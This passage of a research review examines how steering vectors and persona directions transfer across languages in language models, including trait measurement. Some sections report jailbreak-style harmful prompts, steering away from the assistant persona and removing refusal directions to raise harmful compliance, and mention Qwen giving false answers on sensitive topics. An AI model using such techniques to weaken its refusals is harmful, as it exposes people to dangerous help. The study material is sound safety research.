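Models also differ in how much of the steering effect carries over to other languages. *PRISM* (2026) took a direction from each of five languages and tested it in the other four, using models that call software tools. In Qwen, the directions raised the target behaviour by 59 percentage points in their own languages and 64 points in the others. In Llama, they raised it by 24 and 14 points, a ratio of 0.57. Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions and the strongest transfer. Among the models, Ministral had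 the most similar directions overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but the smallest effects, at about 6 points. The researchers could apply only limited steering strength to Ministral.

### Figures of speech as a test of style

A personality shows partly in style, and style might depend more on the language than refusals do. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested this with idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm. They used four models and six languages: English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each figure of speech in each language, they averaged the activations for up to 500 examples that people had labelled as figurative, then subtracted the average for plain image captions. They then asked the models to continue new captions, without mentioning style.

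A DeepSeek model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs. Over 408 combinations of model, figure of speech, source language and target language, steering with a direction from another language raised the average share of continuations containing the figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and six showed a significant decrease. For example, a German metaphor direction led Qwen3-8B to call a kitchen the "heart of the home" in English.

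Metaphor rose most, by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Steering with a language's own sarcasm direction also had little effect, with a significant increase in only 38% of model-language combinations, so the small gain for sarcasm does not mean that sarcasm is tied to one language.

Liu and colleagues then split each language's direction into two parts. They averaged the directions from the other languages and removed the component along this average from the language's own direction. They scaled the average and the remainder to the same length before steering with each. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's continuations that contained the intended figure of speech, averaged over the figures available for each language.

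| Language of the text | No steering | Native direction | Average of the other languages | Native direction without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Across all four models, the average of the other languages' directions matched or beat the native direction in 15 of 24 cases. Removing the shared part from the native direction made it perform worse in all 24.

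An average of foreign directions can work better than a native direction because averaging makes the shared part a larger share of the result. In the example with 0.8 shared and 0.6 language-specific parts, adding five foreign directions gives a shared part of 5 × 0.8 = 4. The five language-specific parts are at right angles to each other, so their sum has a length of only 0.6 × √5, or about 1.34. After scaling the total to length one, the shared part is 4 ÷ √(4² + 1.34²), or about 0.95, compared with 0.8 in a single native direction. Removing this average from the native direction and scaling the remainder to length one leaves a shared part of only about 0.12.

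Chinese and Italian do not fit this example well. In both, the native direction kept most of its effect after Liu and colleagues removed the shared part, so something specific to the language must also contribute. Developers steering a model in several languages might still do better by averaging directions from several of them than by relying on English alone.

The languages may share something broader than metaphor or idiom. Image captions differ from figurative writing in genre and tone as well as in literalness, so the directions could partly make text less like a caption. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, steering still worked on average in the models they tested. But steering with the average of the directions for other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one. Personality directions can have the same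 problem if extraversion, agreeableness and a chatty style all change the text in similar ways.

Steering also made the continuations less coherent on average, but the share that were both figurative and at least understandable and relevant rose in all four models.

### Source and target languages

According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric* that persona vectors for evil transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than in the opposite direction. This is encouraging for anyone who has only English data, although Yoo and colleagues do not give the size of the difference.

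The similarity of two directions cannot by itself explain an asymmetry, because the cosine similarity between the English and Swahili directions is the same in either order. At least two other factors matter: how well the direction estimates the trait, which depends on the source language, and how strongly the model responds to a good direction, which depends on the target language.

As a made-up example, suppose the effect is the product of the direction's quality and the response. If the quality is 0.9 for English and 0.6 for Swahili, and the response is 1.0 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, then the effect is 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Swahili.

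| Direction from | Text in | Effect | Effect ÷ effect of the target's own direction | Effect ÷ effect of the same direction at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English | Swahili | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Swahili | English | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same model and directions, transfer looks better from English to Swahili when researchers compare a direction's effect in the target language with that of the target language's own direction, but better from Swahili to English when they compare it with the direction's effect in its source language, as the transfer ratio does. A claim about asymmetry is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison the researchers used.

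Xu and colleagues used the first comparison, testing whether a direction taken from one language could be used to detect a value concept in another at least as well as that language's own direction. This worked mainly from high-resource to low-resource languages. In BLOOMZ, which has more even training data across languages, transfer was fairly balanced except for the languages with the least text. They report that differences in how well the model handled each language did not fully explain the pattern.

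Liu and colleagues compared the effects directly and found nearly the reverse. Of their six languages, Bengali has the least text online. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.6 points. German directions raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while directions from other languages raised it in German by 19.4 points.

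Part of this contrast comes from the averaging. Each average covers five target languages, but the Bengali one leaves out Bengali text, which responded least, and the German one leaves out German text, which responded very well. This accounts for roughly 4 of the 12 points between 18.9 and 6.7. The remaining gap suggests that the Bengali directions were at least as good as the German ones.

The weak response in Bengali also depended on the model. In Ministral, directions from other languages raised the Bengali rate by 4.4 to 8.7 points. Qwen3-8B also did worse than Ministral when told directly to write the intended figure of speech in Bengali, succeeding 20.8% of the time compared with 61.1%. Steering probably cannot produce a style that the model can barely write on request.

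The way researchers collect examples may explain why Bengali was a good source here while low-resource languages were poor sources for evil. Liu and colleagues used figurative sentences that people had collected and labelled, so the model only had to read Bengali. Persona vectors usually come from the model's own replies, and a model that writes poor Swahili will give poor examples of an evil Swahili speaker. If Kim and Kang used the usual method, the asymmetry may partly reflect how well the model writes in the source language.

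Fine-tuned weight changes have a similar asymmetry. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that the gain from such a change depended mostly on the language receiving it, and tended to be smaller when that language's syntax differed more from the source language's. The study measured task performance, so its findings may not hold for personality. But a weak response in the target language could limit the effect of a weight change as much as that of a steering vector, even if the text fully triggers the change.

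### What steering results imply for deltas

A successful steering test shows that a direction works in the other language but, as the rank-one example showed, it doesn't show that text in that language would trigger a delta. The researcher also chooses how large a vector to add. Liu and colleagues added one as long as a typical activation at the chosen layer, and the Indic-language experiment on refusals used one about 27% as long as the activation. A trained delta may not add a vector that large, even in English. Tests at several strengths, including the strength the delta actually produces, are therefore better evidence about deltas than a test at one large strength.

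Research on refusals suggests that steering with English directions and training in English can give different results. English directions increased refusals across languages in BabelSteering, but *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that preference training in English alone was not enough to make models safe in other European languages, even for the kinds of harm that the training covered. This is possibly because text in other languages did not trigger the English-trained change strongly enough. Training on several languages could improve safety without reducing general performance. The two studies don't directly compare the methods, because increasing refusals is easier than making a model reliably safe.

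Researchers could use persona vectors to test whether a delta responds to another language. Anthropic proposes using these vectors to monitor how a model's personality changes during training. *Intrinsic Guardrails* found that vectors taken from a model before harmful fine-tuning still worked afterwards, and that amplifying some of them kept misaligned behaviour below 3%. Researchers could take an extraversion vector from an unedited model, add an English-trained delta, and measure how far activations move along the vector during English and Swahili conversations. A much smaller movement in Swahili would suggest that the Swahili text is not triggering the delta. Equal movement with little change in the Swahili replies would suggest that the delta is triggered but has little effect on what the model writes in Swahili. Only trait scores are available for Sun and colleagues' Korean and Chinese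 models, so either explanation could account for the smaller effects.

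## How persona directions differ across languages, and what that predicts for low-resource languages

Steering studies usually cover only a few languages, and seldom those with the least text. Yoo and colleagues extracted a persona direction, the Assistant Axis, in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. In languages with less text online, the axis was shorter and less similar to the English one. The lower similarity suggests that a change trained in English would have a weaker effect in a language such as Swahili, but the shorter axis suggests that it could have a stronger one, because a shift of the same size would cover more of the axis.

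### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

The Assistant Axis is the direction from a model's activations when it plays other roles to its activations when it replies as its default assistant. The original English version comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which researchers collected 1,200 replies for each of 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. They averaged the activations of the replies that another language model judged to fully play the role, first within each role and then across all roles. They then subtracted the result from the average for the model's ordinary replies.

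Yoo and colleagues repeated this with 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translated into the other 30 languages. The smaller sample reproduced the published English axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964. They grouped the other languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl. Eleven had more than 1% (high-resource), ten had between 0.1% and 1% (medium-resource), and nine had less than 0.1% (low-resource).

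At layer 32, halfway through the model, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Similarity ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, and its correlation with a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.774. Low-resource languages had the lowest average at every layer, although the gap narrowed in later layers.

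Even a cosine of 0.378 is substantial, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. Yoo and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the best match for the axis was "recommendations", "policies", "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". Most of the axes therefore seem related to giving help, though the Swahili match, "subsidies", is hard to connect with an assistant.

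Measurement noise explains little of the difference between languages. Two English runs gave axes with a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs gave 0.886. If the errors are random and independent, noise reduces the measured similarity between the two languages to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, times its true value. Correcting for this raises the English–Swahili similarity only from 0.378 to about 0.41. However, the correction would miss mistakes in the Swahili translations if both runs used the same ones, and no native speakers checked them.

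How the model splits text into tokens explains part of the pattern. Qwen splits low-resource languages into more and shorter tokens, and languages with more tokens per character had axes less like the English one. A language's share of Common Crawl still predicted how similar its axis was to the English one after Yoo and colleagues controlled for this. Similarity to English in basic vocabulary made no significant difference once they controlled for Common Crawl share.

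### Chinese and the other models

Chinese does not fit the trend. It has one of the largest Common Crawl shares, and Qwen's developers probably used more Chinese text than that share suggests. Yet the Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one. Its average similarity to the other non-English axes was 0.509, while those axes had an average similarity of 0.785 to one another. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English.

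Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona contains an extra component for following rules. Qwen3 models decline or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, and "adherence" was among the words the Jacobian lens found at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. This is thin evidence, since the same list included sexual vocabulary. If they are right, more training text doesn't always bring a persona closer to the English one, because what developers train the model to do in each language also matters. An English personality delta might then affect Qwen's Chinese replies less than the amount of Chinese training text would suggest.

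Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same general trend, but it was weaker in Llama. The correlation between Common Crawl share and similarity to English was 0.834 in Gemma and 0.482 in Llama. The correlation between Common Crawl share and the length of the axis was 0.835 in Gemma and 0.529 in Llama. These correlations show how consistently the measures rise with Common Crawl share, not how much they rise. Still, the weaker pattern in Llama is a reason not to predict a transfer ratio from Common Crawl share alone.

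### A smaller gap with persona vectors

The gap between languages also depends on how researchers find the direction. Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with persona vectors for the assistant character, which they found using Anthropic's method. For contrast, they used five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-32B.

| Resource level | Assistant Axis: similarity to English | Persona vector: similarity to English | Persona vector: length |
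|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.846 | 0.918 | 17.47 |
| Medium | 0.777 | 0.860 | 13.12 |
| Low | 0.577 | 0.713 | 8.85 |

The order is the same with both methods, but the low-resource languages look much closer to English with persona vectors. Changing the method made more difference than changing the language. In all three language groups, persona vectors were more similar on average to the English persona vector than to the Assistant Axis in their own language. For low-resource languages, the averages were 0.713 and 0.596. The 0.378 for Swahili therefore comes from one way of measuring a persona, and another could give a considerably higher number.

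Neither direction is a Big Five trait. *The Assistant Axis* compared 240 traits and found that the main direction of variation ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to ones such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The assistant persona may therefore overlap more with conscientiousness and low neuroticism than with extraversion or openness. The directions for extraversion and openness could differ between languages more or less than the assistant direction does.

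### Steering with the English axis and with a language's own

Yoo and colleagues tested whether the differences affect behaviour by steering Qwen3-32B with each language's own axis and with the English one. They used 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, in prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering away from the assistant state at a coefficient of −0.50 raised this to 57.7%. Averaged over the negative coefficients, the rate was only 2.1 percentage points higher with a language's own axis than with the English one.

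The 2.1-point difference is small for axes with such different directions, but the whole effect of steering away from the assistant was small too. The difference is about a third of the 6.6-point rise at −0.50, although this comparison is rough because the 2.1 points are an average over several coefficients and the 6.6 points are the result for one. If only the part of the English axis that lies along a language's own axis had any effect, a cosine similarity of 0.7 would reduce the effect by 30%. The behaviour may therefore match the geometry better than the small difference suggests.

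Steering towards the assistant state had a larger effect, cutting the rate to 22.9% at a coefficient of +0.75. The language's own axis again worked slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant only at +0.25, where it was 1.8 points. At high strength, either axis worked, so a test at one large coefficient could miss a real difference between languages. An average over nine languages could also hide a larger difference in Swahili or Javanese.

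### Two opposite predictions

If an English-trained delta adds a push of length 5 along the English persona vector, the part of the push along another language's vector is 5 times the cosine similarity between the two vectors. That averages 4.6 in high-resource languages and 3.6 in low-resource ones. If this part determines the size of the effect, the effect should be about 22% weaker in low-resource languages, which we call the angle prediction.

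The distance prediction also takes into account how far apart the model's persona states are. The length of a persona vector is the distance between the average activation with the persona and the average without it. This distance is about half as large in low-resource languages, so the same push covers more of it: 40%, compared with 26% in high-resource languages. Per unit of push, the shares are

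0.918 ÷ 17.47 = 0.053 in high-resource languages

0.713 ÷ 8.85 = 0.081 in low-resource languages

The effect should then be about 53% stronger in low-resource languages. The distance prediction might also help explain why Kim and Kang's evil vectors transferred better from high-resource languages. If they did not scale the vectors to a common length, the vectors from high-resource languages may have been longer.

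The right prediction depends partly on whether the shorter distances are real or come from weak role-play. Suppose a persona prompt in Spanish moves the model's activations by 18 units and its trait score by 3 points. In Swahili, the model plays the part less fully, so its activations move by 9 units and its score by 1.5 points. Each unit corresponds to a sixth of a point in both languages. The states are closer together in Swahili because the model's behavior changes less, and a push from an English delta would have no more effect in Swahili than in Spanish.

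Role-play was weaker in low-resource languages. The judge rated the model as fully playing the role in 82.4% of replies in high-resource languages, 68.4% in medium-resource ones and 37.9% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues built the Assistant Axis only from replies that met this standard. When they included all replies, the correlation between the length of the axis and Common Crawl share barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.908, so uneven filtering did not cause the trend. Weak role-play could still have caused it, because the unfiltered replies include all the failed attempts, and the replies that passed may have been less vivid in Swahili than in Spanish.

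Averaging can also shorten a vector. If two roles each move the activations by 10 units but in directions at right angles, their average is about 7.1 units long. If a model represents roles less consistently in Swahili than in English, its average Swahili vector would be shorter even if each role moved the activations just as far. Misclassified replies would also shorten the vector by mixing ordinary answers into the role-play average. Purely random error, however, tends to make the difference between two averages slightly longer.

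Yoo and colleagues tried to test the distance prediction by holding the behaviour constant. They took unsteered replies that scored highest for harmfulness and measured how far the model's state had moved from its default along the English axis. The distance was 8.0% of the average activation length in high-resource languages, 7.2% in medium-resource ones and 5.7% in low-resource ones. The model apparently moved less in low-resource languages to reach equally harmful answers. But each group had only two or three languages, and the confidence intervals for the high-resource and low-resource groups overlapped. Measuring along the English axis also misses movement in other directions, so it would understate how far the model moved in a language whose own axis differs from the English one.

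### Sentiment directions without role-play

Shorter directions also appear when nobody asks the model to play a role. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) found directions for positive and negative sentiment in each language by contrasting lists of strongly positive and strongly negative words. They used the base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, with three to four billion parameters each.

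The English and Javanese directions were very similar, with cosines between 0.91 and 0.98 in the three models. But in every model, the Javanese direction was the shortest of the five languages compared. In Qwen3, its length was under 200, while the Chinese direction reached about 1,150. If distance mattered most, the English direction should have been especially effective in Javanese.

The table shows how often a model steered with the English direction continued a neutral sentence with the intended sentiment and in the right language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Chinese and Japanese; the medium-resource languages are Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque; and the low-resource languages are Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese.

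| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.2% | 69.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.8% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8% | 25.1% | 7.2% |

Steering was least successful in the low-resource languages, although the scores combine failures to produce the intended sentiment with failures to reply in the right language. In Javanese, Gemma produced the intended sentiment in 62.5% of its continuations and the right language in only 66.0%, compared with 95.0% and 99.8% in English. These percentages measure the model's output after steering, not the change from the unsteered model, so they do not give transfer ratios.

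The distance prediction was partly right, because strong pushes disrupted Javanese more. At a coefficient of 1, the English direction reduced Javanese output to repeated fragments. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to pushing the model far outside the small region that Javanese text normally occupies. A push can therefore have a larger effect in a low-resource language without producing more of the trait, if the effect is to break the text. The main test with the English direction used a coefficient of 0.5 for all languages, so a different strength might have worked better in Javanese.

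The number of tokens per word may have affected both how similar the directions looked across languages and how long they were. Language models often give the first token of a text an exceptionally large activation, and Laurent and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each word, so the first token counted for more in words with fewer tokens. If positive words tend to split into fewer tokens than negative ones, part of the supposed sentiment direction would reflect token count, which could make directions from different languages look alike. In Javanese, where most words split into several tokens, that part would be smaller and the direction shorter. The steering did depend on sentiment, however. Laurent and colleagues changed only neurons they had selected for their link to sentiment, and in a test with Gemma in Hausa this gave the intended sentiment 66% of the time, compared with 17%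 for random neurons in the same layers.

### Links to English refusals in four African languages

Safety representations allow another check, in languages where developers have done little or no safety training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote versions that fit the local culture. The researchers took the English refusal direction from the difference between harmful and safe English prompts. They computed the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

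retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

The table shows results for the translated prompts at layer 16. A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
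| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Swahili in Llama was the only case above 10%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, and within each language they produced almost the same direction as the translated prompts, with cosines above 0.95. Cultural wording was therefore not the main reason for the weak link to English.

The retained share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the length of the other language's direction relative to the English one, so it combines the two quantities behind the rival predictions. Dividing the published shares by the cosines gives relative lengths of 28% to 60%, so the difference between harmful and safe prompts was shorter than in English in all 12 cases, again without any role-play. But most of the cosines were close to zero, so the difference in angle reduced the retained share far more than the shorter length did.

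The English direction could still have an effect in these languages despite the low numbers, because the researchers compared activations without changing them. In tests that did change activations, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction taken from Chinese, German or Thai raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba from around 58% to over 90%. Similarly, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that the English direction worked well in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction worked best at one layer, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions were most like it at other layers, so a comparison at layer 16 alone could miss some of the similarity.

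These results are compatible if harmful Hausa prompts don't activate the refusal direction, even though activating it would still produce refusals. An English-trained delta could have the same problem, as the rank-one example showed. But the results for the African languages could have other explanations. The models split Amharic into many small fragments, which may distort the activations, and none of the models had explicit safety training in any of the four languages.

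### Refusal as a guide to personality

Personality may transfer across languages better than refusal does. Refusal depends on recognising a harmful request, whereas an extraverted model should sound extraverted on almost any subject. Refusal also comes largely from safety training, which is mostly in English, while the basis for many personas forms during pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* reports that in Gemma 2 27B, the main directions that distinguish roles were nearly the same in the base model as in the chat model.

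In another way, refusal is an easier test than personality, because a model with poor Hausa might manage one stock sentence of refusal but be unable to sound warm or playful through a whole reply. Sentiment is closer to personality in this respect, and the sentiment results were also weakest in low-resource languages.

The results for African languages are therefore more relevant to values that depend on recognising a situation, such as refusing to help with fraud, than to a general change of tone. Even for values, training in English can still affect replies in a language with a weak link to English. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* found some misalignment in Hausa and Yoruba after training on English alone.

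### Choosing a coefficient for each language

The two predictions imply opposite changes to the scaling coefficient for low-resource languages. If a coefficient of 1 works well in high-resource languages, the same effect in low-resource languages would need a coefficient of about 1.29 (0.918 ÷ 0.713) under the angle prediction, but about 0.65 (0.053 ÷ 0.081) under the distance prediction. Using the wrong coefficient would make the effect about half or about twice as strong as intended.

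Both calculations assume that text triggers the delta equally strongly in every language. If Swahili text triggers it less than 65% as strongly as Spanish text does, the advantage that the distance prediction gives Swahili disappears. Sun and colleagues' results fit the angle prediction better, because the effect was much smaller in their Korean models than in the English ones, even at a coefficient of 1.4. But merging two deltas could also have weakened the effect, and Korean is not a low-resource language.

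Researchers who steer models disagree about how to set the strength. Laurent and colleagues recommend adjusting it to the scale of each language's own representations, which would mean a gentler push in Javanese than in English. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for checking facts across languages, does nearly the opposite. It adds one vector to a claim and another to the evidence, and gives the shorter vector a larger coefficient. For vectors of lengths n₁ and n₂, the coefficients are

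λ₁ = λn₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂) and λ₂ = λn₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Both pushes then have the same length, λn₁n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂). This may suit fact-checking, where neither vector should dominate, but it would not prevent the push from being too large for Javanese. The best strength also depends on the task. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), average accuracy peaked at a steering strength of about 0.2 on a test of logical inference but was still rising at 1.0 on a test of recognising paraphrases, and individual languages differed on both.

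Activation capping can alter replies in other languages more than English ones when developers set the cap using English alone. To stop a model from drifting out of its assistant persona, the method sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's default state in each language with the English minimum. The English state was above it, but the states for all 30 other languages were below. The cap would therefore leave an average English reply unchanged and alter an average reply in every other language, with the largest changes in low-resource ones.

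The safest way to choose a coefficient for a personality delta is to test several in each important language and record the trait score, the language of the reply and its fluency. The change at small coefficients shows how strongly the delta affects replies in that language, and the point where fluency drops sets the upper limit. A merged delta needs one coefficient that works acceptably in all the languages. If Swahili replies break down before the trait appears, no coefficient will work, and the model will need training examples in Swahili or a better command of the language.

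## Whether the same trait is being measured in each language

A transfer ratio is valid only if a trait score means the same thing in both languages. If a Korean questionnaire is less sensitive than the English one, a delta that works equally well in both languages will look weaker in Korean. Similarly, a neuroticism delta will seem to have no effect in Bengali if the judge fails to detect anxiety in Bengali replies.

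### Equal scores and equal traits

Psychologists call the property that makes such scores comparable measurement invariance. It holds when equal scores mean equal levels of the trait, whichever language the test is in. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for replacing human tests of AI with purpose-built ones, gives the formal definition. In simplified form, the score on one question is

score = c + u × T + noise

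where T is the level of the trait, u is the number of points the score rises for each unit of the trait, and c is the score when T is zero. Full invariance requires c, u and the noise to be the same in both languages. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only u to be the same.

For their Korean questionnaire, Sun and colleagues cite a 2010 article whose title describes a validation "in elders". Such a study can support using the questions with older Koreans, but its results may not hold for younger adults, let alone for a language model. It also cannot show that a Korean score of 4 matches an English score of 4. Sun and colleagues changed the questionnaire further by replacing the usual rating scale with an interview and a judge.

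The unmodified host models also started from different neuroticism scores, 2.58 in Korean and 1.43 in Chinese. The models, the questionnaires or both could explain the difference. A low-neuroticism vector could therefore lower the Korean score by up to 1.58 points before reaching the bottom of the scale, but the Chinese score by only 0.43.

Scores can also differ between languages within a single model. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. On a five-point scale, 5% is 0.25 points, which is larger than several of the shifts in the Korean and Chinese merging experiment. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about God's love as a source of self-worth. The models may express more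 religious values in Arabic, or the translation may have changed the questions. Xie and colleagues used machine translation, and two researchers checked a sample of the translations.

### Why shifts are safer than raw scores

Comparing a model with its own baseline in the same language removes c:

shift = u × (T after − T before)

A questionnaire that makes every Arabic score a point too high will then do no harm, unless the scores reach the end of the scale. But u remains, so

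measured transfer ratio = (u in the other language ÷ u in English) × true transfer ratio

If u were half as large in Korean as in English, a delta with the same effect in both languages would have a measured ratio of 0.5. The Korean merging scores give a similar average ratio, 0.47, so a less sensitive Korean test could in principle explain the whole shortfall, but nobody has measured u for that test.

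Researchers can estimate u by having native speakers choose Korean and English replies that show the trait at matching low and high levels, then scoring those replies with the test. If the low and high replies score two points apart in English but one point apart in Korean, the Korean test is half as sensitive. Researchers could also divide the delta's effect by the effect of a strong prompt for the same trait in the same language. This cancels u, since it affects both, but assumes that the prompt works equally well in each language.

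Subtracting the baseline also fails if the delta changes c, for instance by making the model readier to agree with any question.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance, especially for measures of values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over an index of emancipative values used in surveys of people. Welzel, who created the index, rejects the demand for strict invariance. Sokolov found that only the part on pro-choice attitudes has it across countries. A test of a language model is unlikely to meet a standard that the original survey does not meet for people.

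### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A model may agree with a statement because of its content or because it tends to agree with everything. Questionnaires use reverse-keyed items to tell these apart. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but a respondent who tends to agree regardless of content will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people. Average answers to the ordinary and reverse-keyed neuroticism items should correlate negatively, but they correlated at +0.68 among models, compared with −0.82 among people. Across the five traits, a general tendency towards one end of the scale explained 81–90% of the variation between models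 and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to every question. Larger models were only slightly less biased, and the commercial models did better but still showed the bias.

A general tendency to agree with items can distort scores on the standard BFI because its scales don't have equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Only two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, so a model that moves half a point towards "agree" on every item gains 0.3 points of openness. The same change adds less than 0.06 points to conscientiousness, which has five ordinary and four reverse-keyed items. If a delta makes a model more likely to agree with items in English than in Korean, openness will seem to transfer poorly even if the trait transfers well.

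However, this cannot explain most of the merging results. If one model always gave the highest answer and another always gave the lowest, their scores would differ by at most 2.4 points for openness, 1.0 for extraversion and neuroticism, and 0.44 for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Seven of the ten published gaps between the high-trait and low-trait models in Korean and Chinese exceed these limits, assuming both questionnaires keep the standard keying. The exceptions are openness in both languages and neuroticism in Korean.

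Studies can distinguish the trait from a bias toward agreeing by reporting ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait from half the difference between the two averages, and the bias from half their sum. If a model averages 4.2 on ordinary items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale where 3 is the midpoint, its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4) ÷ 2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.8. Calculating both scores in each language, before and after adding a delta, would show which of the two had changed.

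Small changes to a questionnaire can also change the scores. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were less consistent than people across differently worded versions of the same tests. *Beyond BFI* (2025) found that the scores of three GPT models shifted considerably with the number of questions in each prompt and with whether the prompt included the earlier conversation. A comparison between languages should keep both settings the same, and it should use more than one translation because translating a test also rewords it.

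Even a consistent self-description may not match behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 on average with these ratings. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

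Contreras compared different models in English, so his result does not show that changing one model's self-description leaves its behaviour unchanged. Researchers could test this in each language by rating the same model's replies to everyday requests with and without the delta.

### Judges outside English

Another language model usually scores the text, whether it is an interview or an ordinary conversation. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested how well such judges recognise depression, which is closely related to neuroticism. They created 12 simulated patients with different levels of depression and generated conversations with a therapist in four languages. The judges then read conversations from two patients at a time and chose the more depressed patient. The table shows how often they were right, excluding ties.

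| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 80.3% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.4% | 45.5% |

Most of the smaller judges' drop in accuracy in Bengali must come from the judges themselves. Xu and Abdullah generated the conversations separately in each language, so the Bengali ones might have shown depression less clearly, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were right about the same Bengali conversations over 90% of the time. The smaller judges' mistakes were also more serious in Bengali. DeepSeek-R1-8B made one error in English, between two patients in the same severity category, and 22 in Bengali, 17 of them between patients in different categories.

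We can roughly estimate the effect on a transfer ratio by assuming that a judge either recognises the difference between two texts or guesses. A judge with accuracy p then recognises the difference in a fraction 2p − 1 of cases, which for DeepSeek-R1-8B is 96% in English and 27% in Bengali. If its trait ratings were equally unreliable, a delta with the same effect in both languages would appear to have a transfer ratio of about 0.28, compared with about 0.93 if GPT-4o-mini were the judge. These figures are approximate because there were only 66 pairs per language, but the choice of judge could affect the measured ratio more than the delta does.

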